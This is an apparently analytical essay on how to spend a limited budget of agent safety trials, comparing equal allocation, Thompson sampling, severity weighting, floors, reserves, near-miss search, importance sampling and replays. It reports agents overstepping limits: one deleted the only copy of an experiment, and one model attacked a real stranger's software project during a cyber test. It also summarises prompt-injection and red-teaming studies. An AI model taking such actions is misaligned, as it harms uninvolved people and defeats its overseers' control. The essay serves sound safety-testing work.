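The calculation assumes that the agent can't skip a step or take another route. It also assumes that each step's chance of success is no higher in real use than in the test, whatever happened before that step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the test does not check this second assumption, and a shared cause can make it false. Suppose a flaw in the set-up makes all four steps succeed in 9% of cases and none succeed in the rest. Testing each step separately would suggest a 9% chance per step, or less than 0.01% for all four in a row, but the agent would complete all four in 9% of cases.

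### When can results be pooled?

Pooling means adding up the trials of several configurations and treating them as one sample. If all 81 office configurations pass their ten trials, the pooled bound is 0.37% instead of 26%. That bound is valid for the average failure rate, $\bar p$, even if the configurations differ, because

$$\prod_{i=1}^{81}(1-p_i)^{10} \le (1-\bar p)^{810}.$$

The pooled bound applies to the average failure rate across all configurations, not to each one. For example, one leak needs files, network and email all set to "allowed". Only three of the 81 configurations allow it, one for each shell setting. Together they get 30 trials, and the other 780 trials can't reveal the leak. Thirty clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% in those three configurations. If they did fail at that rate and the others never failed, the average would be 0.35%, still within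 the pooled bound.

Pooling the three is reasonable because the sandbox in the example prevents the shell from contributing to the leak. More generally, a tester can pool configurations that differ only in settings that cannot affect the failure in question. The tester has to know this from how the harness works, since configurations with different true failure rates can all show zero failures.

The same model can be much more vulnerable with one kind of tool than with another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Combining the two sets of results would have made the graphical interface look safer than it was.

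Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of browser attacks, the upper bound on the model's failure rate would be 2.3%. That bound would not cover attacks through email or files, and attackers sometimes succeeded against the same model in the broader test that Schneier quotes.

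When results differ between groups, recalculating the average with one group left out at a time can show whether it hides those differences. Dhuri found that adding the rules file lowered four agents' average score on hidden tests of their code by 7.7 percentage points. Without Codex CLI, whose score fell by 31.2 points, the drop was only 1.3 points.

Pooling different kinds of harm is risky for the same reason. CAISI's average of 57% combined sending a harmless email with stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage. A tester should therefore calculate a separate bound for each severe harm, counting only the trials in which that harm could have happened.

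## Do methods that chase failures miss rare but severe misuse?

A tester can miss a severe failure in three ways. The list of tests may omit the scenario that triggers it. The configuration may be on the list but get too few trials for the failure to occur. Or the failure may occur but be scored as mild. Only the shortage of trials is a particular weakness of methods that chase failures, although a wrong severity score does more damage when a method also uses it to choose the next trial.

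### Scenarios that are not on the list

Testers can't find a failure in a scenario that nobody wrote, however they divide the budget. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much existing tests leave out. Their system, SafeAudit, uses a language model to list the sequences of tool calls an agent might make and the points where each could go wrong, then turns these into test cases. In one example, a user asks an email agent to forward the quarter's financial figures to the head of billing. The contact search returns both an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the figures to the contractor because that entry came first.

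A new test case might only repeat what an existing benchmark already covers. SafeAudit checks for this in four steps:

1. A language model reads each case in the benchmark and writes a rule that would have prevented the failure.
2. A program picks a small set of rules that together make the agent safe on the benchmark's cases, and a person removes duplicates. This left between 7 and 20 rules for each environment, such as email or travel booking.
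3. The agent attempts the new cases again with the rules added to its instructions one after another. A case leaves the pool as soon as the agent handles it safely.
4. Cases that are still unsafe after the last rule count as uncovered.

The uncovered rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of cases generated. Across 12 environments from three benchmarks, with 500 cases each, it averaged 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. Chen, Yan and colleagues summarise the gap as more than 20%. Those three models are older and cheaper, and the rate for GPT-5 was only 6.6% to 13.4% in the five environments where they tested it.

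The rate is a share of SafeAudit's own cases, because nobody knows how many unsafe behaviours exist in total. It is high partly because SafeAudit instructs its generator to discard cases that a simple rule would block. The rules are also only text in a prompt, so an agent can fail a case by ignoring a rule that covers it. A language model judges which runs are unsafe. For GPT-4o-mini's email tasks, the uncovered rate was 56.4% with one judge and 45.8% with another.

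The measure also tends to overlook intermittent failures. A case counts as uncovered only if the agent fails it on every rerun, and the email environment had 12 rules and therefore 12 reruns. If an agent failed a case in 80% of runs regardless of the rules, and the runs were independent, the case would count as uncovered only 7% of the time. SafeAudit is therefore good evidence that test lists leave out whole scenarios, but weak evidence about failures that happen once in hundreds of runs.

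### Configurations that get too few trials

Testing each prompt only a few times can miss many failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran 5,694 prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, five times each and then 150 times each in a separate round. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe answer in the first round, 790 (16%) produced at least one in the second. The overall share of unsafe answers was almost the same in both rounds (7.50% and 7.54%), so a tester who looked only at the average would have seen no reason to continue.

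Some of the 790 may be grading errors, because the automatic judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of answers. With 150 answers per prompt, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand would flag 14% of harmless prompts at least once. But only 3.8% of the clean prompts later failed on a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, which suggests random grading errors explain a small part of the result.

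That experiment gave every prompt the same number of runs. Methods that chase failures give even fewer runs to configurations that show no failures early on. Suppose configuration A fails in 30% of trials and each failure does one unit of harm, while configuration B fails in 0.5% of trials and each failure does 100 units. B does more harm on average, at 0.5 units per trial compared with 0.3. The tester has 800 trials and uses Thompson sampling with the Beta(1,1) prior, which here counts every failure equally, regardless of harm.

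After *n* clean trials, B's distribution is Beta(1, 1 + *n*), and a random draw from it exceeds 30% with probability 0.7<sup>*n*+1</sup>. Once the tester has a good estimate of A's rate, this is roughly the chance that B gets the next trial. It is 12% after five clean trials, 2% after ten and 0.3% after 15. The expected number of rounds before B has had *n* trials is therefore about

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{0.7^{k}},$$

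which is 699 for 15 trials and 1,000 for 16. B gets about 15 of the 800 trials, with a 7% chance of revealing its failure. Uncertainty about A's rate early in the test adds a trial or two, which hardly changes the result. The table compares this with an equal split and with a version of Thompson sampling that multiplies each draw by the correct severity.

| Method | Trials of B | Chance of seeing B fail | Average failures seen | Average harm seen |
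| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Equal split | 400 | 87% | 122 | 320 |
| Thompson sampling, ignoring severity | About 15 | 7% | 236 | 243 |
| Thompson sampling, with severity | About 400 if B never fails, nearly 600 on average | 87% | About 65 | About 360 |

A tester who ignores severity finds nearly twice as many failures as with an equal split, but sees less harm in total. In 93% of tests, the tester would find over 200 minor failures and never see the severe one.

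### Why long-run guarantees do not help

Thompson sampling has strong mathematical guarantees about regret, which here is the number of failures the tester gives up by not always testing the configuration that fails most often. A trial of B finds 0.295 fewer failures on average than a trial of that configuration, so a method with low regret rarely tests B.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any method that performs reasonably well whatever the true failure rates must still give B a minimum number of trials. When the budget *T* is very large, the minimum is about

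$$\mathbb{E}[n_B] \approx \frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{kl}(p_B, p_A)},$$

where kl is the measure of how easily trials can distinguish two rates. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that Thompson sampling achieves this minimum for pass-or-fail results. In other words, they proved that in a long test it gives B about as few trials as any sound method can. A later analysis, *Thompson sampling* (2026), covers results with normally distributed noise and finds that the typical number of trials follows the same formula. With some other versions of the method, the number can grow even more slowly.

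For rates of 0.5% and 30%, kl is 0.329, so the formula gives B about 20 of the 800 trials. The direct calculation of about 15 is more reliable for a budget this small, but the formula shows how slowly the number of B trials grows with the budget. Multiplying the budget by ten adds only about seven. A 95% chance of seeing B fail at least once requires 598 trials of B. An equal split reaches that number with a budget of 1,196 trials, while Thompson sampling would, by the formula, need more than 10<sup>85</sup>.

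UCB explores more, so it does better here. With *c* = √2, it would give B about 72 of the 800 trials, which would have a 30% chance of revealing the failure. But in the long run, B's trials under UCB also grow only with the logarithm of the budget.

### How much do severity scores repair?

With the correct severity, Thompson sampling chooses B whenever B's draw exceeds about 0.3%, rather than 30%. B gets about 400 trials even if none of them fail. The long-run guarantees now favour B because it has the higher average harm.

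The correct score helps epsilon-greedy much less, because B's observed failure rate stays at zero until its first failure. With *ε* = 0.1, B would get one initial trial and about 40 random ones, and together these give a 19% chance of seeing the failure.

*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that when bandit methods designed to minimise average regret do very badly, the most likely cause is that the best option did badly in its first few trials and the method then seldom returned to it. The chance of a regret larger than *x* falls only about as fast as 1/*x*, so very large losses are more common than the average suggests. This rate applies mainly to continuous measurements and may not hold for pass-or-fail trials. But a run of passes is a poor start for a method that chases failures, and B passes all of its first 100 trials 61% of the time. The method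 therefore needs to keep testing B for a long time even when it finds no failures.

The severity score also has to be roughly right. The next table repeats the Thompson sampling calculation with different scores for B, while A's score stays at 1.

| Score given to B | Trials of B if it never fails | Chance of seeing B fail |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1 | 15 | 7% |
| 5 | 63 | 27% |
| 10 | 105 | 41% |
| 30 | 218 | 67% |
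| 100 (correct) | 407 | 87% |

A scale can rank failures correctly and still be badly wrong about how severe they are. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn about wrong scores, but their own 1-to-5 scale could give B at most five times A's weight. In this example, B needs a score above 60 for its score times its failure rate to exceed A's. With a lower score, the number of trials it gets again grows only with the logarithm of the budget.

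Testing cannot easily correct the scores, because results that would show the true harm are rare. *Best arm identification in rare events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) studies a similar problem in online advertising, where few people who see an advertisement buy the product but each sale is valuable. Its method assumes the advertiser knows in advance an upper limit on each advertisement's payoff. A security tester may not know such a limit for a failure that nobody has seen.

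The harm from one trial of B has a standard deviation of about seven units, so estimating B's average harm with a standard error of 0.1 units, half the gap between A and B, would take about 5,000 trials of B. With 800 trials in total, the tester has a good chance of seeing B fail but cannot show from the results that B is worse than A. The decision to run so many trials of B depends on a judgement about severity that the tester made before testing.

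### Failures that look mild

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) scored 410 runs of an office agent from L0 (no harm) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). The levels in between depend on whether an action can be undone, affects other people or gives someone new access. For example, an agent reaches L6 if it emails private data to an attacker and then deletes the sent message.

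Three frontier models then scored 188 of the runs, and their scores matched those of a rule-based program in 86% to 97% of cases. But all three rated every L6 chain as L4. Their ratings counted the harm of sending the email but not the further harm of the next step. If each level meant ten times as much harm as the one below, this error would understate the harm by a factor of 100, enough to lower B's score to A's.

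There were only three L6 chains, so the result needs a larger test. But it shows that a high agreement rate can hide the most important errors, because a judge could get all three wrong and still match the program in 98% of runs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also warns that simple agreement rates can greatly overstate how consistent judges are when most cases are of one kind.

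A failure can also go uncounted. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's experiments, a defence removed the email-sending tool from an agent running GPT-4o mini, much like setting email to "off". The measured success rate of attacks fell from 40% to zero. But in one of the 55 runs with this defence, the agent still reached the attacker by adding the attacker's address to a calendar invitation. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it recorded the run as safe. An adaptive method that relied on this check would have counted 55 safe runs and moved its budget elsewhere.

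Another defence, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40%. However, runs at L5 or L6 rose from one in 50 to three. That rise could easily be chance, but a tester who counted only successful attacks would have missed it.

Agents can also do serious damage while completing their task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved.

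Asking a model to read the logs is only a partial solution. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in long runs. At best, a model found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. These mistakes were steps that led the task astray, whether or not they did harm, and a harmful action such as deleting a directory may be easier to spot. Checking the state of the files and accounts after each trial would catch such a deletion without relying on a model.

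### Why recorded trials cannot settle the question

The airline replay by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury had only six to 17 recorded trials per scenario. A scenario like B would show no failures in 92% to 97% of recordings of that length. No method can find a failure that was not recorded, so the replay could not show which methods would have missed it.

If B did fail once in its recording, the replay would greatly overstate how often it fails. One failure in 17 trials is a 6% rate, more than ten times B's true rate, and with fewer recorded trials the rate would be even higher. An adaptive method would then find the failure much more easily than in a live test. The recordings therefore cannot represent a scenario that fails once in 200 trials.

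Maji and Ghose Chowdhury describe the 24 scenarios that never failed as trivial and count the trials spent on them as wasted. If these scenarios had the average number of recorded trials, they had about 280 between them. Even if each had a 1-in-200 chance of failing per trial, there would be about a one-in-four chance of recording no failures at all. Avoiding these scenarios may have saved trials, or it may have left rare failures undetected, which should worry a security tester. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that a scenario with few trials and no failures is unexamined rather than verified safe.

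A useful recording would need 598 trials of each scenario to have a 95% chance of including a failure that happens once in 200 trials. For 70 scenarios, that is nearly 42,000 trials, or about $20,000 at 48 cents each. Measuring the failure rates accurately would take several times as many trials.

### When is the miss systematic?

Equal allocation did well in the example because there were only two configurations. If B were one of the 81 office configurations, an equal share of the 810 trials would be ten, which would have a 5% chance of revealing the failure. That is no better than Thompson sampling did with two configurations. A 50% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 200 trials takes 139 trials, so the office budget is enough for only five configurations. If a tester has many more than five and misses the failure, it is probably more because of the size of the budget than the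 method.

The result also depends on where the severe failure occurs. Suppose it occurs in A, once in 200 trials, alongside A's frequent minor failures. Thompson sampling without severity scores gives A about 785 trials and has a 98% chance of revealing it, compared with 87% for an equal split. Chasing failures therefore works well for finding severe misuse if it happens in the configurations that fail most often. That overlap is plausible for permissive configurations, which allow more harmful actions, but no published experiment appears to have measured it across permission settings.

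Finally, A gets so many trials only because the method counts the same minor failure hundreds of times. A method that rewards only new kinds of failure, such as EcoFuzz, would not count the repeats.

Methods that chase failures systematically miss a severe failure when three conditions hold. First, the failure occurs in a configuration that otherwise rarely fails. Second, another configuration keeps producing failures that the method counts every time. Third, the severity scores are missing, too low to offset the difference in failure rates, or multiplied by an observed failure rate of zero. A larger budget helps little under these conditions, because the method spends nearly all the extra trials on failures the tester already knows about. The tester can attribute the miss to the method if an equal split of the budget would probably have found the failure.

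## How can rare, severe misuse be found on the same budget?

Floors, reserves and rewards for new kinds of failure move trials towards where undiscovered failures could be. Near-miss scores, importance sampling and multilevel splitting get more information from each trial, but they need a measure of progress towards harm, or a degree of control over the test, that a tester may not have.

### Floors and reserves

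A floor is a minimum number of trials that every configuration receives, whatever its results. It stops an adaptive method from abandoning a configuration after one lucky pass. With epsilon-greedy, the office tester had about a 47% chance of seeing a failure from a configuration that fails 30% of the time. A floor of three trials raises that chance to at least 66% and uses 243 of the 810 trials.

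Every configuration should get a fixed minimum number of trials. If the tester instead assigned 243 trials at random, about four of the 81 configurations would get none.

No affordable floor catches rare failures. Three trials have only a 1.5% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 200 trials.

A reserve is a block of trials that the adaptive method cannot reassign, set aside for configurations where severe harm is possible. If a failure occurs in 0.5% of trials, a reserve of 100 trials has a 39% chance of revealing it, rising to 63% with 200 trials and 78% with 300.

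To choose the configurations, the tester can list the severe harms and work out from the harness which permissions each one needs. Past failures are a poor guide, since the harm may never have happened. Reserving trials for these configurations is easier than scoring severity, because the tester only has to judge that a harm is bad enough to look for, not how many times worse it is than a misplaced file. But this leaves fewer trials for everything else, and the tester may have guessed wrong about where the danger is.

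### Rewards for new kinds of failure

A novelty reward counts only failures of a kind the tester has not seen before, much as EcoFuzz counted only new paths. In the earlier example, one configuration has frequent, mild failures and another has rare, severe ones. Thompson sampling without severity scores gave the second configuration about 15 of 800 trials. If repeated kinds of failure count as passes, the second configuration gets about 300 trials, and the chance of seeing the severe failure rises from 7% to 78%.

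This gain shrinks as the number of configurations grows. Once the tester has found the common failures, most of the 81 office configurations seem equally unlikely to reveal new ones, and the method comes close to equal allocation. The results also depend on how kinds of failure are defined. Too narrow a definition counts trivial variants as new, while too broad a definition treats an email to the wrong colleague and an email to an attacker as the same failure, so the method gives little priority to finding one after it has found the other.

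Testers can also build breadth into their choice of tests. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for ordinary requests that lead an agent to cause harm across several services. It allocated runs among scenarios in a simulated environment with 30 services and 914 tools, but did not vary permission settings.

The system records what each tool needs before it can run, what it changes and what harm it could do. It then links two tools if the first can supply something the second needs. For example, a tool that creates documents can supply the document that a sharing tool needs. To write a scenario, the system picks a type of harm, starts from a tool that could cause it and follows random links backwards. It then writes a harmless request that would lead the agent through that sequence of tools.

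Each agent faced five rounds of 50 scenarios. Up to a quarter of each round went to variations on paths that had already caused harm, and up to another quarter to repairing paths where the agent had got stuck. The rest, always at least half, went to exploring new random paths. The table compares the averages over four agents with those of two earlier methods. STAC chains harmless tool calls into a harmful sequence, and TRACE splits a harmful task into smaller requests.

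| | X-AgentRed | STAC | TRACE |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Scenarios that ended in harm | 19.2% | 10.5% | 2.7% |
| Tools used at least once | 41.5% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Share of tool use on the ten most used tools | 24.3% | 43.2% | 48.9% |
| Tool calls per run | 23.2 | 7.8 | 3.3 |

Variations on harmful paths caused harm in 27.7% of cases, compared with 18.0% for fresh random paths and 15.5% for repaired paths. The 192 harmful scenarios followed 190 different planned paths, so few repeated a sequence. Jung and colleagues caution that different tool sequences can still share a cause.

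The comparison has other weaknesses. X-AgentRed's runs were much longer, so 250 of them cost more than 250 of STAC's. Against Claude Opus 4.8, X-AgentRed led STAC by 19 harmful scenarios to 15, a difference that could be due to chance. A scenario counted only if two AI judges both rated it harmful, and counting those that either judge rated harmful would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points. The rates also count minor and severe harms equally, so they measure breadth but not severity.

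A permission tester could still use the backward search to choose a reserve. The tester would start from a severe harm, trace what each step needs, and list the permissions that must be on for that harm to occur, including combinations the tester might not have thought of.

### Near misses

A near miss is a trial in which the agent moves towards a harmful action but does not complete it. Suppose an agent deletes a shared archive in 0.5% of trials, and in another 10% it prepares the command and then stops. Ten trials have only a 5% chance of showing the deletion but a 65% chance of showing at least one near miss.

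In *CONTRA*, published in July 2026, Nöther and colleagues built their search around such a signal. They looked for setups that seem harmless but lead an agent to misuse a skill, an installable file of instructions for using a service. The search varied the agent's files, including its list of regular chores, but not its permissions.

For each skill, a model proposed two to five harmful actions, such as deleting messages in bulk. The search for each action began with a freshly installed agent and repeated these steps up to 25 times:

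1. Pick an earlier configuration from an archive of everything tried so far.
2. Have a language model write five altered versions, each with one file changed. The changes must not request the harmful action or try to trick the agent into it.
3. Run each version once with simulated tools.
4. Have a judge model decide whether the agent performed the action, and rate the whole run's safety from 1 (worst) to 5.
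5. Stop if the agent performed the action and the safety rating is 3 or lower. Otherwise, add the version to the archive with a near-miss score.

If the judge gives probability *P* that the action happened, and *s* is the safety rating, the near-miss score is

$$h = s \ln P.$$

Scores are never above zero, and those nearer zero mean the run came closer to harm. A run with *P* = 10% and a safety rating of 2 scores −4.6, while one with *P* = 1% and a rating of 5 scores −23.0. The search picks configuration *i* from an archive of *N* configurations with probability

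$$\frac{\lambda}{N} + (1-\lambda)\frac{e^{\gamma(h_i-h_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\gamma(h_j-h_{\max})}},$$

where *λ* = 0.2 and *γ* = 0.4. This means that 20% of the probability is spread evenly over the archive and the other 80% strongly favours near misses. If an archive of ten holds one configuration with a score of −4.6 and nine with −23.0, the near miss has an 82% chance of being next and each of the others has about 2%. Nearly all of that 2% comes from the random share, which keeps the search from getting stuck on one promising idea.

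The search found a harmful configuration for 75.1% of the 473 skills and for 39.2% of the 1,590 target actions, after eight rounds on average. A separate judge rated 91.8% of the successful configurations as harmless in themselves. Most successes needed two or three changed files, and 68.7% involved the file of regular chores, which the agent works through without a user present. In one case, a chore to tidy up old messages and a personality that valued tidiness together led the agent to delete messages in bulk.

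The search succeeded for 38.2% of a subset of 309 actions, compared with 7.8% for planting instructions in tool results and 1.3% for asking the agent directly. These comparisons do not include the same search without the near-miss score, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from that score.

The 75.1% also doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the search stopped at its first success. A configuration it found might fail in half of its runs or in one of 200, and the tester would have to run it again to find out how often. A full search for one harm takes up to 125 runs, so the office tester has enough runs for about six full searches.

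Near misses are useful only if they predict failures. An agent that often starts harmful actions may reliably stop before completing them, and another may fail without any near misses first. In Liu and Tong's smart-contract experiment, the signals meant to predict discoveries did no better than chance. A tester should therefore use near misses to guide some trials and choose the rest at random, as CONTRA does.

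### Looking for the worst outcome

Most bandit methods try to maximise a total or an average. Carpentier and Valko, in *Extreme bandits* (2014), set a different goal, which is to maximise the largest single result:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le t\le B} X_t\right],$$

where *X<sub>t</sub>* would be the harm observed in trial *t*. One of their motivating problems was detecting intrusions into computer networks, where the most extreme event matters more than the typical one.

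Searching for the highest average harm and searching for rare, severe harm can favour different configurations. Suppose every trial of configuration D does some harm, and the chance that it exceeds *x* units is *x*<sup>−3</sup>. Configuration E does harm in only one trial in ten, and the chance that it exceeds *x* units is 0.1*x*<sup>−1.5</sup>. Average harm is 1.5 units for D and 0.3 for E, so an ordinary bandit method would settle on D. But E is 100 times as likely to do more than 100 units of harm, and the worst of 400 trials would average about 31 units for E and 10 for D.

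Carpentier and Valko's method, ExtremeHunter, uses the larger results so far to estimate how quickly each option's tail falls off. When an option has few results, the method allows for the possibility that it could produce more extreme ones than those results suggest. Repeats of a known harm don't raise the maximum, so aiming for the maximum also discourages a tester from collecting them.

The method extrapolates from fairly bad outcomes to very bad ones. That may work if an agent's leaks range from one address to a whole customer list. But if a configuration either does nothing harmful or deletes the database, its clean trials contain no fairly bad outcomes to extrapolate from. Agent tests usually record only a pass or a failure, so a tester would first need a graded harm score, such as Owiredu-Ashley's scale from L0 to L6, and a judge that can tell an L6 from an L4.

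### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare failure more common during testing, then corrects the results to recover its normal rate. If *p*(*y*) is the normal probability of a run *y*, and *q*(*y*) is its probability under the altered test, the estimated failure rate after *N* runs is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}F_i,$$

where *F<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise.

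Suppose the office agent fails only when a tool breaks in the middle of a task. A tool breaks in 1% of ordinary tasks, and the agent then fails half the time, so its overall failure rate is 0.5%. In 100 ordinary trials, the tester has a 39% chance of seeing any failure. If the tester makes the tool break in half the trials, about 25 of 100 will fail. The tester then weights each failure by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated overall failure rate is 25 × 0.02/100, which is 0.5%. This estimate is as accurate as one from about 6,600 ordinary trials.

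The same example shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose the agent also fails every time it meets one kind of web page, which appears in 0.5% of ordinary tasks. The true failure rate is then 1%. If the altered test includes such a page in only one trial in 10,000, a test of 100 trials will miss it 99% of the time and give an estimate of about 0.5%. In the other 1% of tests, that one failure has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate by 50 percentage points. The estimate is correct on average, but almost every test gives a figure that is too low.

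#### Changing the model instead of the task

A failure can also be rare because the model makes an unlikely series of random choices on an ordinary task. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make such a failure more common by adjusting the model's weights. They train the altered model with a reward for moving towards the chosen event and a penalty for departing too far from the original. They then sample from the altered model and reweight each output by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models.

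The method was tested on more than 300 events in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a particular word fragment in a short text, chosen because its true probability could be calculated separately. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. But with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates fell within an error that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Estimates this rough can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not 0.5% from 1%.

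The estimates become unreliable when the altered model rarely produces some of the routes by which the original would reach the event. Yang and colleagues warn that their checks on the weights can't rule this out, because the weights don't reflect routes that never appear in the samples. A weak penalty for departing from the original model made the problem worse. The altered model settled on a few easy routes, and the estimates came out far too low, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

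Agents add two obstacles. First, the tester needs access to the model's weights, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not give to outside testers of their main models. Second, a run's importance weight is the product of one ratio per token. The texts in these experiments had at most 50 tokens, but an agent may write thousands. If the ratio averaged 0.999 per token, the importance weight after 10,000 tokens would be about 0.00005, and small differences between runs would produce enormous differences in importance weight. For now, testers can more easily apply importance sampling to the tasks, by making broken tools or hostile pages more common.

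### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into stages and saves the runs that get furthest. Suppose an agent leaks a password once in 1,000 trials, after finding the password, opening an outside connection and sending the data. If each stage has a 10% chance of following from the one before, the tester can:

1. Run 100 trials until the agent either finds the password or finishes, and save the state of the ten or so that find it.
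2. Start 100 new runs from those saved states, and save the ten or so that open a connection.
3. Start 100 more from there, and count how many send the data.

The estimated failure rate is the product of the three observed proportions. If the new runs were independent, these 300 runs would estimate the rate as accurately as about 3,700 complete trials. In 300 complete trials, the tester would have only a 26% chance of seeing the leak even once.

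Splitting avoids a weakness of testing each step from a prepared state. In the earlier example, a flaw made all four steps succeed in 9% of cases and none in the rest, but testing the steps separately gave an estimate below 0.01% for the whole sequence. Splitting continues from states the agent reached itself, so 9% of runs would pass the first step and all of those would finish, giving the correct estimate of 9%. But if only one or two runs reach a stage, every later run continues from them, and the result depends heavily on whatever was unusual about them.

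Yang and colleagues describe how Webb and colleagues used this approach to estimate rare safety violations in computer vision, where a numerical score provided the levels. They point out that many harms by agents have no such natural score. A leak has stages that could serve as levels, but an agent can delete a directory with one command. The tester must also be able to save and restore everything the agent has read, along with its files and any outside accounts.

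### Repeating a severe event

After a severe failure, a tester can restart the agent from just before it to see how often the failure recurs. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

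One such case in 43 runs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.06% to 12%, and narrowing that range with complete runs would be slow. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) instead restarted the agent from just before the attack. They edited the summary that the agent keeps of its work on long tasks, as it stood at that point, and let the agent continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools and no internet connection.

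The edits made it possible to test what would have stopped the attack. Even with 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test, the model attacked in every replay. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate under that instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Anthropic ran its own replays. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These rates apply only to an agent that has already reached that point, because

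$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{reach the point}) \times P(\text{attack} \mid \text{reach the point}).$$

If one run in 43 reaches such a point, a rate of 83% there means an overall rate of about 2%. Replays can measure the rate at that point using little of the budget, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how often runs reach it.

A model may also behave differently if it notices that the replay is a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it noticed too often. Replays also can't uncover a kind of harm that nobody has yet seen. To look more widely, the team built 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation, ran eight models on them, and found that models other than Mythos 5 also make such attacks.

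A permission tester can use replays to compare settings directly. After a severe failure, the tester could restart the agent from the same earlier point with the network set to "ask first", then with the shell off, and see which change prevents the failure. Everything before that point would still have run under the original settings, so a promising setting would also need some complete trials.

### A plan for 810 trials

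The office tester can combine the cheaper remedies without changing the budget.

| Part | Trials | Cost at 48 cents each |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Floor: three trials of each of the 81 configurations | 243 | $117 |
| Reserve: 100 trials of each of the three configurations that allow files, shell and network together | 300 | $144 |
| Adaptive trials | 267 | $128 |

The three reserved configurations differ only in their email setting. An agent with all three permissions can read private files, run programs on them and send the results anywhere without asking. If a severe failure depends on that combination and happens in 0.5% of trials, the reserve alone has a 78% chance of revealing it. Equal allocation gives these configurations 30 trials in total, which have a 14% chance of revealing it.

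The floor should come first because it can expose faults in the test itself, such as a check that misses failures. The adaptive trials should come last. For these, the tester can use Thompson sampling with a low starting estimate of the failure rate, reward only new kinds of failure, and raise the priority of configurations with near misses. If a severe failure has appeared by then, some of the 267 trials would be better used to replay it.

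The next table shows what happens if the guess about which settings are dangerous is wrong. The severe failure still happens in 0.5% of trials, but only under the settings in the first column. The last two columns count only the floor and reserve trials. Including the adaptive trials could only improve these figures.

| Settings under which the severe failure can happen | Equal allocation | The plan | The plan, with the whole reserve on the fully open configuration |
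| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Files, shell and network allowed | 14% | 79% | 79% |
| Files, network and email allowed | 14% | 42% | 79% |
| Files, shell and network allowed, email off | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Files and network allowed, shell off | 14% | 4% | 4% |

The plan still helps if the dangerous behavior requires email instead of the shell, because one of the reserved configurations allows everything. Putting the whole reserve on that configuration would cover any set of permissions that is dangerous when allowed. But it would almost certainly miss a failure caused by a missing permission, such as an agent uploading a report to a public site because it can't send email.

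In the last row, the plan does worse than equal allocation. For example, an agent without a shell might send a confidential file to an online converter because it cannot convert the file itself. None of the reserved trials could reveal this, and only nine of the floor trials could. If the adaptive trials happened to be spread evenly, they would raise the chance of finding it from 4% to about 9%, still below the 14% from equal allocation.

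The plan also weakens the evidence about ordinary failures, even if the guess is right. A configuration that fails in 10% of trials has a 27% chance of failing at least once in its three floor trials, compared with 65% in ten trials. After three clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 63%, compared with 26% after ten. A tester who has to approve or reject each of the 81 configurations should therefore choose a larger floor and a smaller reserve.

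A tester who mainly wants to find the severe failure does not need a very reliable guess. Suppose the danger lies either in the reserved configurations or, as in the last row, entirely outside them. The plan is then more likely than equal allocation to find it if the guess has more than about a 13% chance of being right.
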